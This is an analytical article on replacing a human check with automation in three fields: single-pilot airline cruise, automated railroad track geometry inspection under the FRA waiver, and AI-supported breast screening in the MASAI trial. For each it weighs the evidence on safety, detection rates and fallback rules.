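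Two pilots also make mistakes. In another crew the captain, already back in his seat, also proposed Lisbon without noticing the closure. Three of the nine crews calculated their landing distance without the thrust reversers, which still worked, and so ruled out every nearby airport. Niedermeier and Buch could not tell whether this was deliberate. Since no crew flew the scenarios with both pilots on duty throughout, the experiment cannot show how many errors a normal crew would have made or caught. The sample was also too small for statistical analysis, and Niedermeier and Buch offer the results only as a guide to possible hazards.

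The experiment tested the procedures directly, so it was more informative about them. In 11 of the 18 runs the returning captain broke the 15-minute rule, for example by calculating the landing performance or joining the decision. Pilots called the rule artificial. The rule for waking the colleague to restore the two-pilot crew worked well when the trigger was a specific warning light. It worked less well for the sick passenger, where the lone pilot had to judge when to apply it, and five of the nine waited until a diversion was unavoidable.

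### Noticing that a pilot is incapacitated

A pilot can become incapacitated suddenly, as in a heart attack, or so gradually that nobody is sure anything is wrong. In a simulation that Harper and colleagues published in 1971, fellow pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice gradual incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen use this average as the standard that a detection system must meet, although a single simulation from more than fifty years ago is weak support for it.

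They judge that no existing system meets the standard. A colleague can see closing eyes, sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask a question if something seems odd. Eye trackers may struggle with sunglasses or changing light, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. Software that looks for illogical inputs can't detect a problem when there are no inputs, and a pilot in cruise may have nothing to do for long periods. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes, but if a pilot became ill at a random moment, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times the benchmark. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

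The study's survey suggests that subtle incapacitation is common. For *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) surveyed European pilots in late 2023 and analysed 6,300 of the 6,645 complete responses. According to a companion report, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), the 4,161 respondents who gave details of incapacitation had noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. By contrast, Roelen and colleagues cite a medical incapacitation rate of at most 0.45 per million flight hours.

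The survey figure is uncertain. The questionnaire did not define subtle incapacitation, and the answers probably include plain tiredness, which pilots mentioned most often. Pilots with a case to report may also have been more likely to respond. But the count leaves out every case that the colleague failed to notice. Many respondents said they had fallen asleep themselves or seen a colleague do so, so the pilot who should notice a colleague's incapacitation is sometimes asleep.

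The evidence from actual flights is old, but it shows a large difference between flights with one pilot and flights with two. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data for 1980 to 1989. Charter and similar flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, and all the deaths occurred on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. By the 3/*n* rule, 51 recoveries without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The comparison also overstates the protection that eMCO would remove, because the second pilot would still be on board and a modern autopilot would keep the aircraft stable until that pilot took over.

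### Waking up to an engine fire

The second experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, examined how soon a sleeping pilot can take over after being woken. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) reports that the researchers planned for ten crews to fly twice each. After ten months of recruiting, they had five crews (ten pilots), and each crew flew once. The researchers offered no pay beyond expenses, and extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) were a sensitive subject among pilots.

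The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after three to four hours' sleep. The first officers then slept in their cockpit seats while the captains flew. In two crews, the first officer rested for the full two and a half hours, and an engine fire started 40 minutes later. In the other three, an airport closure cut the rest short, and the fire started about four minutes after the first officer woke.

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent steps, pushing the fire button after roughly one minute and releasing the second extinguisher after about two. This is weak evidence that being woken does no harm, because a study of five crews could have detected only a very large difference. Fischer and colleagues also note that grogginess generally affects accuracy more than speed. One of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs and cross-checked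 his own actions.

The captains' fatigue may have been a greater concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. However, they had been awake since the middle of the night and could not have coffee or snacks. No crew flew the same route with both pilots on duty, so Fischer and colleagues could not determine how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

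### "Not demonstrated" and "shown unsafe"

In June 2025 Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA adopted the conclusion with the qualifications that it used today's cockpit as the reference and held within the limits of the research. The main gaps were incapacitation monitoring, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, cross-checking and toilet breaks.

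The study did not find that eMCO is dangerous. That would require evidence that eMCO raises the risk of an accident by more than people will accept, and the study estimated neither the increase nor an acceptable limit. The burden of proof was on the substitute, as in a non-inferiority test, so a lack of evidence was enough for it to fail.

Part of that lack came from the manufacturers, who told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot, but not what the monitoring system would consist of or what it could detect. They also gave no details of the displays that would help a returning pilot catch up, so Zon and Roelen could not estimate how effective these systems would be. A better system than any they examined may exist, but it cannot count as evidence until the manufacturer lets someone test it.

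For cross-checking and incapacitation, the conclusion rests partly on missing information, but the researchers also looked for existing technology that could do the second pilot's job and found it inadequate. Better documentation alone would therefore not be enough, and a manufacturer would need new technology.

According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency began in 1984 to let single pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two, because no data specifically showed that similar Citations already flown by one pilot were less safe than the models flown by two. In September 2026 it announced it would withdraw the exemptions, citing safety concerns and widespread non-compliance with them. These are small jets, so the case is weak evidence about airliners, but it shows that an arrangement can last for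 decades when regulators require proof of harm before refusing it.

### The manufacturers' case and the pilots' case

According to Zon and Roelen, manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. The experiments partly support this. Pilots flying the A350 alone gave the medical scenario a median mental demand rating of only 3 out of 10, and all nine dealt correctly with the hydraulic warnings. But the rating for the hydraulic failures was 7.9, and several pilots said that older Airbus models would have been much harder to handle.

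A stronger argument is that eMCO might make other parts of the flight safer. EASA's test is the overall level of safety, so better-rested pilots at landing could in principle make up for weaker checking in cruise. Zon and Roelen could not say whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested. Only one of the two first officers who completed their rest in the A320 was clearly less tired than his captain afterwards.

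Pilots mostly based their arguments on what they had found missing in the simulator. Almost all the A350 participants were concerned about losing cross-checks, and some A320 pilots said that juniors would have fewer chances to learn from experienced colleagues. They also worried about pressure not to wake the other pilot. If airlines used the rest periods to schedule longer flights, interrupting a rest could leave the crew legally unable to reach the destination. A first officer would then have to consider that risk before waking the captain for a sick passenger who might recover. Zon and Roelen assumed that the limits on flying time would not change, and on that assumption they also expected no economic benefit from eMCO.

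The opposition extends beyond pilots. The International Transport Workers' Federation announces in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it has joined the campaign "Safety Starts with 2" on behalf of cabin crew, air traffic controllers, engineers and others. Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but neither motive is evidence of whether a detector works.

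### Testing the substitute beside the second pilot

EASA's rulemaking task still aims at a framework for eMCO, but work has shifted to developing and testing advanced cockpit technology on flights that keep both pilots. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* reports that the agency had already said in January 2025 that the cockpit would have to change first. In September 2026, Ryan reported that developers had demonstrated AI cockpit systems in Cologne.

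EASA wants a future "smart cockpit" to monitor the crew's alertness and performance, and says that data from normal two-pilot operations must show the safety benefit of new technologies. Engineers call this parallel running, in which the substitute works alongside the person before replacing them. It would supply the comparison that both simulator experiments lacked, and a failed detector would do little harm because the second pilot would still be there.

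Parallel running could produce useful evidence on subtle incapacitation fairly quickly. At the survey's rate of two cases per 1,000 flight hours, colleagues would notice about 300 cases in 150,000 hours. If the detector caught all 300, its miss rate for such cases would probably be below 1%, but cases that both the colleague and the detector missed would go unrecorded. Medical incapacitation is much rarer, at 0.45 cases per million hours, so collecting 300 cases would take more than 600 million flight hours. Most of that evidence would have to come from simulators.

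## US railroads: automated measurement in place of track inspectors

US freight railroads have run automated inspection equipment alongside human track inspectors for years, and in 2026 some began to halve the human inspections. A track inspector's functions are officially listed, unlike a second pilot's, which researchers had to work out scenario by scenario. The Track Safety Standards of the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US regulator, cover drainage, vegetation, the shape of the track and its components. Inspectors look for problems such as loose fasteners, decayed ties, washed-out ballast (the stones under the track) and objects on the line. They walk or ride in a hi-rail vehicle, which has extra wheels for running on rails. Busy or fast main lines need two visual inspections a week.

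The automated equipment, called a track geometry measurement system, uses lasers, cameras and motion sensors mounted on a special car or an ordinary train to measure the position of the rails. The Federal Railroad Administration's proposed rule *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) lists the main measurements: gauge (the distance between the rails), alignment (how straight they are), crosslevel (the difference in their heights) and profile (how level they are). The system compares each measurement with the limit for the track's class. The class also determines the speed limit, which is 60 mph for freight trains on Class 4 track, for example.

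The automated system is mainly a measuring instrument, so its accuracy is far easier to establish than a language model's. FRA requires measurements from repeated runs at the same place and speed to agree within an eighth of an inch. Engineers can also shift the rails of a test track by a known amount and check whether the system measures that shift.

Other equipment uses machine vision. High-speed cameras photograph the track, and software that often uses machine learning identifies components and flags damage. Interface Journal's *Moving to Performance-Based Automated Track Inspection* describes a railroad that uses such cameras to inspect joint bars, the metal plates that connect two lengths of rail. These systems could eventually take over part of visual inspection. But the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress, concluded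 that they had not yet proved as accurate or reliable as visual inspection. It also said that no combination of existing technologies could detect every defect in the standards. Railroads do not need machine vision to qualify for the reduced inspections that FRA now allows.

### What people and geometry systems find

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) directly compared human inspectors with automated measurement. At each of two sites, in Virginia and Texas, four FRA inspectors rode over the track one at a time and pressed a button wherever they saw a problem. A geometry system made four runs over the same track, and specialists removed likely false alarms from its output. An independent consultant checked the reported places and added problems he had found himself.

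The inspectors missed 57% of the problems on average, and the geometry system missed 66%. The inspectors raised more false alarms, 8% compared with 0.7%. After adjusting for how readily each raised an alarm, the researchers found no overall difference between the inspectors and the system in telling bad track from good.

Although the inspectors and the geometry system tied overall, they differed in what they could detect. The inspectors were better at finding the full range of conditions that needed maintenance, while the system was better at finding safety-critical conditions that involved geometry. At one spot, at least one inspector noticed that water from what looked like a separated culvert pipe was washing the ballast away, but the geometry system did not detect it.

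| Condition | Visual inspector | Geometry system |
|---|---|---|
| Small change in gauge or crosslevel | Easily missed | Measures it |
| Washout that has not yet moved the rails | Can see it | Cannot detect it |
| Raised spikes, moderately worn ties | Can see them | Generally misses them |
| Poor rail surface | Can see it | Generally filters it out |
| Crack inside the rail | Cannot see it | Cannot detect it; needs a separate test |

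The miss rates may not match those in routine work. The inspectors had to stay in the vehicle, although they would normally get out for a closer look. The geometry system rode on a hi-rail vehicle too light to press the track into the shape it takes under a train. Any problem that everyone overlooked, including the consultant, also went uncounted.

The track workers' union, BMWED, says that geometry systems can detect only 26% of track defects and that the other 74% need a human inspector. Those figures are the union's own, but it also quotes data from two railroads' filings. BNSF's inspectors recorded 7,142 defects, of which 156 concerned geometry, and Union Pacific's recorded 645, of which 16 did. On each railroad, more than 97% of the defects inspectors found were therefore of kinds that geometry systems don't measure.

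In the same data, the geometry system found 719 defects on BNSF, several times as many geometry defects as people found there, and 35 on Union Pacific, about twice as many. But BNSF's inspectors recorded at least 42 severe geometry defects, while the system recorded 10. These counts don't give a miss rate or account for how often each method covered the track.

Both methods can also fail on the same stretch of track. In September 2021 an Amtrak train derailed on a curve near Joplin, Montana, killing passengers. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, neither five geometry runs between July and September 1 nor a visual inspection two days before the accident had found defects there. But the inspector had noticed a rougher ride since the railroad fitted new joints in July. During that last inspection he pointed out the joints to a manager, and they drove on without stopping to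 look. He had been averaging more than 13 hours per working day. The NTSB concluded that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". FreightWaves' *NTSB* reported that the agency also wanted more automated inspections because they could reduce derailments.

### Seven years of test programs and refusals

Commuter railroads began to replace some visual inspections with geometry runs as early as 1974. The large freight railroads started in 2018, when FRA approved the first of six test programs. Each railroad was to add runs by unattended geometry systems and reduce visual inspections in phases, moving to the next phase only after meeting safety targets. No railroad kept to its original timetable.

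BNSF completed its program in January 2021 and moved to a waiver (an exemption from the inspection rules) that covered more of its routes. FRA refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver in 2022, and the last test programs ended that November. Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* reports that FRA also rejected requests from BNSF and Union Pacific to expand their programs.

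BNSF challenged FRA's refusal in court. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals called FRA's reasons "arbitrary and capricious", according to *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, an article by AII, which supports the waiver. The ruling concerned the quality of FRA's reasoning and did not establish that fewer visual inspections are safe.

From 2019, an advisory committee that included railroads and unions tried to agree on how automated inspection could meet some of the legal requirements. Its working group met 11 times, and FRA closed the task in March 2024 without a recommendation. In October 2024, FRA proposed requiring geometry runs three times a year on most main lines, but said the runs were "not a substitute for visual track inspections".

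In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the industry, asked for a waiver that would let its members partly replace track inspectors with automated measurement. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) granted a modified version on December 5, 2025.

### How the waiver works

The waiver lasts five years and is open to any railroad that accepts its conditions. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) tightened most of what AAR had proposed.

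| | AAR's request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Geometry runs | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time allowed to deal with a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time allowed for a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | None: on notification |
| When full visual inspection returns | After two months above a limit | The next inspection week |

A geometry defect is a measurement outside the limits for the track's class. It is severe, or a "multiclass drop", if the track would meet only the limits for a class at least two levels lower. The waiver allows at most 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles tested. If a railroad exceeds either rate, it must return to two visual inspections a week. This rule is a fallback, meaning that it returns the task to people when a measured condition is no longer met.

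Suppose a railroad groups several routes with 1,000 miles of track, so that the limits are 20 defects and one severe defect per run.

1. On Tuesday the geometry system covers all 1,000 miles and reports 24 possible defects, none of them severe.
2. A qualified employee reviews the data and rejects three as errors, such as a false gauge reading where two tracks cross. That leaves 21, or 2.1 per 100 miles.
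3. The railroad has 24 hours from this review to protect trains from the defects, for example by lowering the speed limit. Employees must also verify each defect on the track.
4. The railroad has to calculate both figures by Saturday. Since 2.1 is above the limit, inspectors must cover the whole group twice a week from Sunday.
5. The railroad repairs the track and runs the system again. If it now finds 15 defects and no severe ones, the figure is 1.5, and the railroad can go back to one visual inspection from the following Sunday.

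The fallback to people is fast and doesn't require proof that the substitute failed. One weakness is that the waiver's 24 hours start only after an employee has reviewed the data, and FRA requires prompt review but sets no deadline for it. FRA's 2024 proposal would have given railroads one hour from the moment the system passed over the defect.

Averaging defects across a group of routes can also hide a bad route. If 100 of a group's 1,000 miles had 10 defects and the other 900 had 9, the group would pass with 1.9 defects per 100 miles, although the worst route had five times the limit. BMWED objects that BNSF put nearly 24,000 miles of track into just two territories. A complete run over both could find more than 470 defects without exceeding the limit. FRA tells railroads to group routes with similar traffic and operations, and lets them change the groups only once a year.

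A railroad must report every derailment on waiver track within 24 hours and send monthly lists of inspections, defects and derailments. FRA can suspend the waiver if its own inspectors' findings differ significantly from the railroad's.

### What the metrics leave out

The two limits are based on track geometry, which is only a proxy for safety. A railroad that runs the system more often and repairs what it finds will usually have fewer geometry defects. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that anyone is still catching the loose bolts and blocked culverts. Those defects could build up while the railroad stayed well below both limits.

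With fewer visual inspections, defects that only a person can see could go unfound for longer. For a rough estimate, suppose inspectors miss such a defect 57% of the time, as in FRA's field study, and each inspection is an independent chance to find it. The defect would then remain for an average of 6.4 days with two evenly spaced inspections a week, 12.8 days with one a week, and about 28 days with the two a month that AAR proposed. An obvious washout would be found sooner, but halving the number of inspections would still double the average delay.

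The fallback also depends on the automated system's own defect count, so a system that misses more defects is less likely to trigger it. If 1,000 miles of track had 30 actual geometry defects, a system that missed 20% of them would find 24, which would trigger the fallback. A system that missed 40% would find 18, and the railroad would keep its reduced inspections. Employees verify only the defects that the system reports. FRA may run its own geometry cars over the same track and compare the results, which would catch a faulty system, but the waiver does not require it to.

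Defects found per 100 miles are also a poor basis for comparing the protection that people and geometry systems provide, because a loose bolt and a badly twisted track each count as one defect, and people cover the track several times as often. BMWED's totals for BNSF, 7,142 defects found by people and 719 by geometry systems, therefore do not show that people provide ten times the protection. The drop in geometry defects that railroads cited from the test programs also does not show that the track as a whole is safer.

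Derailments matter more than defect counts, but they are rare. The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) told Congress that no train had derailed because of track geometry in any test territory. NTSB counted 592 such derailments nationwide between 2012 and 2022, a little over one a week, so a test territory could easily have none by chance. The result also covers only the derailments that a geometry system is best placed to prevent. It leaves out other kinds, which fewer visual inspections would be more likely to cause.

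The test programs produced less evidence than their length suggests. CSX's ran for 32 months without ever going below the usual two visual inspections a week, and several other railroads never went below the legal minimum. Such programs can show what a geometry system adds to full human inspection, but not what happens when people inspect less. FRA says in the waiver that data from a railroad that does not reduce inspections cannot support reducing them. It concluded from the programs that geometry runs had "potential safety benefits".

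A better test would give every route the same automated geometry runs and randomly assign each route to either one or two visual inspections a week, as breast screening trials have done with patients. Independent inspectors could then walk samples of both groups and count the remaining defects. The waiver requires an annual before-and-after comparison of track conditions, which is weaker because weather, traffic and maintenance also change from year to year.

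### The industry's case and the unions' case

Railroads argue that geometry systems find defects earlier and more accurately than people. GoRail (2025), an industry campaign group, points out that the systems measure track under the weight of a loaded train, which an inspector on foot cannot do. The Association of American Railroads' *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* adds that fewer visual inspections expose fewer workers to danger. Railroads also say they could send inspectors to higher-risk places.

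FRA answered that it needed data to confirm the claims about earlier detection, injuries and efficiency. It invited railroads to propose ways to measure each benefit and set some standards for those measurements. For instance, a fall in injuries among train crews would not show that fewer inspections had protected inspectors. But the measurements are voluntary, and a railroad that doesn't make them can still halve its visual inspections.

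The unions' strongest point is that railroads never needed a waiver to use geometry systems. All the largest railroads already used them, and BMWED supports running them more often as long as visual inspections continue at the same rate. The waiver's benefits must therefore come from fewer visual inspections, perhaps because the savings pay for something safer. A letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025) similarly objected that AAR's plan would reduce inspection for every kind of defect in return for a possible improvement in finding some of them.

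FRA responded by allowing a smaller cut, to one visual inspection a week. It chose that frequency because it was the most common in the test programs, and said that railroads should demonstrate it widely before any further reduction. The smaller cut limits the possible harm, but it doesn't show that one inspection a week is enough. The U.S. Department of Transportation described the waiver as making "only minor changes" to non-automated inspection, which is hard to reconcile with halving its frequency.

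Opponents also criticised the time AAR wanted for dealing with defects. Larsen and Titus (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, wrote that existing rules required immediate action. FRA shortened the periods to match BNSF's earlier waiver and said it had seen no problems with BNSF meeting them.

### The first months

Union Pacific began using the waiver on March 29, 2026, on about 2,200 miles of track. BNSF followed on April 5 in its southern territory and planned to add its northern territory in July. BMWED says it has confirmed that both railroads cut visual inspections to once a week where the waiver had taken effect. The World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026) reported in June that CSX intended to do the same.

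BMWED also says that neither Union Pacific nor BNSF supplied the full geometry measurements that the waiver requires, and that none of Union Pacific's groups had complete inspection coverage in the baseline period. If so, it will be hard to tell later whether the track got better or worse. The union supports a bill in Congress, the Secure Tracks Act, that would require two visual inspections a week.

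Norfolk Southern's track through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on August 2, according to the union. Trains derailed just west of the city on August 11 and October 23, after two earlier derailments there in 2026. But the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reported the railroad's statement that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated ones only as a supplement. If that is correct, the derailments are not evidence about reduced inspection, and under FRA's own rule, neither are the months in which Norfolk Southern had no derailments. FRA plans to decide after the waiver's first year whether railroads may reduce visual inspections further.

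## Breast screening: AI in place of a second radiologist

The railroads' test programs could not show whether fewer human inspections lead to more derailments, because derailments are too rare. Missed breast cancers are also rare, but Swedish researchers enrolled enough women to count them. Their trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used one radiologist instead of two for most examinations and then followed the women for two years. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that, as of January 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

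### What the second radiologist adds

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), a practice called double reading. If they disagree or are unsure, a consensus meeting or a third reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the first report on the MASAI trial, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second radiologist therefore reads about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

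If both radiologists miss a tumour, the woman gets a clear result and may find a lump herself a year later. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and preventing them is the main reason for having a second reader. The number of interval cancers per 1,000 women screened is in effect the programme's escape rate.

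Interval cancers can also occur without a reader's mistake, because some tumours grow after the screening and others do not show up on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. A careless reader would therefore raise the interval cancer rate by less than one might expect, since a careful reader would miss most of these cancers too.

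### How the MASAI trial worked

From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Hardly anyone opted out. Each examination went through these steps:

1. A radiographer took the mammogram. Software then assigned it at random to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, without telling the woman or the radiographer which.
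2. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
3. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. If the AI failed to produce a score, the examination got standard double reading.
4. The radiologist could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist first read the images unaided and then with marks that the AI had placed on suspicious areas.
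5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, the instruction was to recall the woman unless the AI was obviously wrong.
6. The researchers counted the interval cancers over at least two years.

In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, and they rolled a die before each session to choose it.

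MASAI did not test an AI working alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram and only radiologists could recall a woman. In the first 40,000 AI-supported examinations, 92% scored below 10 and so had one reader instead of two. The AI gave that reader a risk score and sometimes marks on the image. Because the trial tested both changes at once, it cannot separate any harm from removing the second reader from any benefit of the AI's help.

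### The results

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the number of readings comes from the earlier report by Lång and colleagues on the first 80,000 women.

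| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists (first 80,000 women) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Screening missed 19.5% of cancers with AI (sensitivity 80.5%) and 26.2% without it (sensitivity 73.8%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's programme, which also uses double reading, caught about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, so the control group's sensitivity was not unusually low. Screening wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy women in both groups (specificity 98.5%). Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings.

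The interval cancers in the AI group were also no more serious than those in the control group, unlike the AI's misses in the Danish chest X-ray study. The AI group had 38 interval cancers that were larger than 2 cm or more advanced, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 of the types that tend to be more aggressive, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively, and the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the differences.

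The gain in sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers found at screening and much less from a fall in interval cancers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. That is about 75 more cancers found at screening, compared with about 11 fewer interval cancers. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms, finding those cancers raised the sensitivity and led to treatment without protecting anyone.

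The panel considers this unlikely to explain much, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But Lång and colleagues also found more in situ cancers with AI, 60 compared with 38 without it. These have not invaded the surrounding tissue, and some never do. The next screening round should help to settle the question, because fewer dangerous cancers should turn up then if the AI found them earlier. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to check.

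### A result that depends on 175 cancers

The researchers tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, which they defined in advance as having at most 20% more interval cancers than the control group, a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper limit was below 1.20, AI-supported reading met the criterion.

The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Allegretto wrote that AI-supported mammography "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%", which treats the observed ratio as an established effect.

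The interval is wide because interval cancers are rare. Multiplying the rates by the group sizes gives about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 175 among nearly 106,000 women. The precision of the ratio depends almost entirely on these two counts. If they are *a* and *b*, the confidence interval runs from the observed ratio divided by *k* to the observed ratio times *k*, where

*k* = exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)).

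With 82 and 93 cancers, *k* is about 1.35, which reproduces the published interval. If two more women in the AI group had developed interval cancers, the upper limit would have been about 1.21 and the AI would have failed.

With so few interval cancers, AI-supported reading could pass as not much worse than double reading only if its observed interval cancer rate was about 11% lower, and it was 12% lower. By the same calculation, if the two methods were equally good, AI-supported reading would have passed less than a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 945 interval cancers, or about 540,000 women at the Swedish rate. Lång and colleagues had expected at least 80% power from 100,000 women. At the rates observed in the trial, they would have had that much power only if the AI's true effect was to cut interval cancers by more than a fifth.

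The margin was also wide relative to the second reader's contribution. It allowed 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women (20 per cent of 1.76). Double reading finds only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 than single reading, and without it some of those would be found at the next screening, not as interval cancers. Dropping the second radiologist without adding AI might therefore have stayed within the margin. Lång and colleagues say they considered both interval cancers and workload when choosing the margin, but under the European Medicines Agency's draft guideline, other expected advantages do not justify a wider margin.

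The trial's 2023 safety analysis used an even looser test. It judged the AI-supported procedure safe because screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, above a minimum of 3. That minimum was reasonable as a rule for stopping the trial in an emergency, but exceeding it is almost no evidence that the procedure preserved the protection a second reader provides. Double reading found 5.1 per 1,000, and a single radiologist without AI would probably have found well over 4, which would also have passed.

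The final detection rate is the better evidence. If the AI had failed to make up for the second reader, detection should have fallen by up to 0.44 per 1,000, but it rose by 1.4 per 1,000. For the change in the interval cancer rate, the upper end of the confidence interval was an increase of about 0.28 per 1,000. Together, these results make a good case that the women in the trial lost no protection. Either measure alone would be weaker evidence, because some of the additional cancers detected may be harmless and the interval cancer rate is imprecise.

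### Other versions, scanners and readers

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the main results were published. When a trial follows women for two years, the supplier will often have replaced the software before the results come out.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of the model on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. Radiologists had found 737 cancers in these examinations, and another 200 women later had interval cancers.

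| Share of examinations that scored 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms by radiologists | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The new version looks better for cancers found at screening and unchanged for interval cancers. But an update can keep the average the same and still change who gets a second reader. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it. Under MASAI's rules, those 24 women would have had two readers with the old version and one with the new. Eleven of the cancers that radiologists had found also dropped below 10, and at least three of those had looked suspicious to both radiologists.

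Researchers can run old mammograms through each new version of the AI, and Lång and colleagues are storing the MASAI trial's images for that purpose. This is far cheaper than another trial, but it shows only how the scores change, not how radiologists would respond to them, which was part of what MASAI tested.

The scanner and the site also matter. All the MASAI mammograms came from one model of scanner and were read at a single centre in Malmö. Transpara's makers set the scores so that each would go to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7% scored 10 in the first part of the trial. In Norway, where the same version was used with another manufacturer's scanners, 10% of examinations scored 10. The Norwegian programme would therefore have kept a second reader for noticeably more women if it had used MASAI's threshold.

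Sweden also screens women every 18 months to two years. A country with a longer gap between screenings will have more interval cancers, including more that began after the mammogram, so the Swedish rates and the ratio may not apply there. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so it is unclear how well the results hold for groups that are rare in southwest Sweden.

The readers' experience may be the hardest part to reproduce. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Lång and colleagues think programmes with less experienced readers might need different rules about who may read alone.

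They also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI once studies have reported that it is safe. A trial of under two years with experienced readers could hardly detect that. Randomisation also protected the radiologists' skills, because about half the time they were reading control-group mammograms without AI. A programme that adopts the AI for everyone loses that practice. New radiologists would learn from the start with the AI's scores and marks on the screen, and for most mammograms no colleague would check their work. A programme could keep some unassisted double reading, partly to train its radiologists and partly to measure whether their miss rate is rising.

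### AI as the second or only reader

In MASAI, the AI decided whether a second person would read the mammogram. Using the AI as the second reader replaces that person more directly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The researchers knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months.

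The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Both figures are far below MASAI's, probably because the long follow-up included many cancers that were not yet visible at screening. The AI also flagged 25% of the interval cancers. Its specificity was slightly lower than the reader's, 94.3% against 95.2%, which means about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. This qualified as non-inferior under a margin of 5 percentage points, although a loss that large would have doubled the false alarms.

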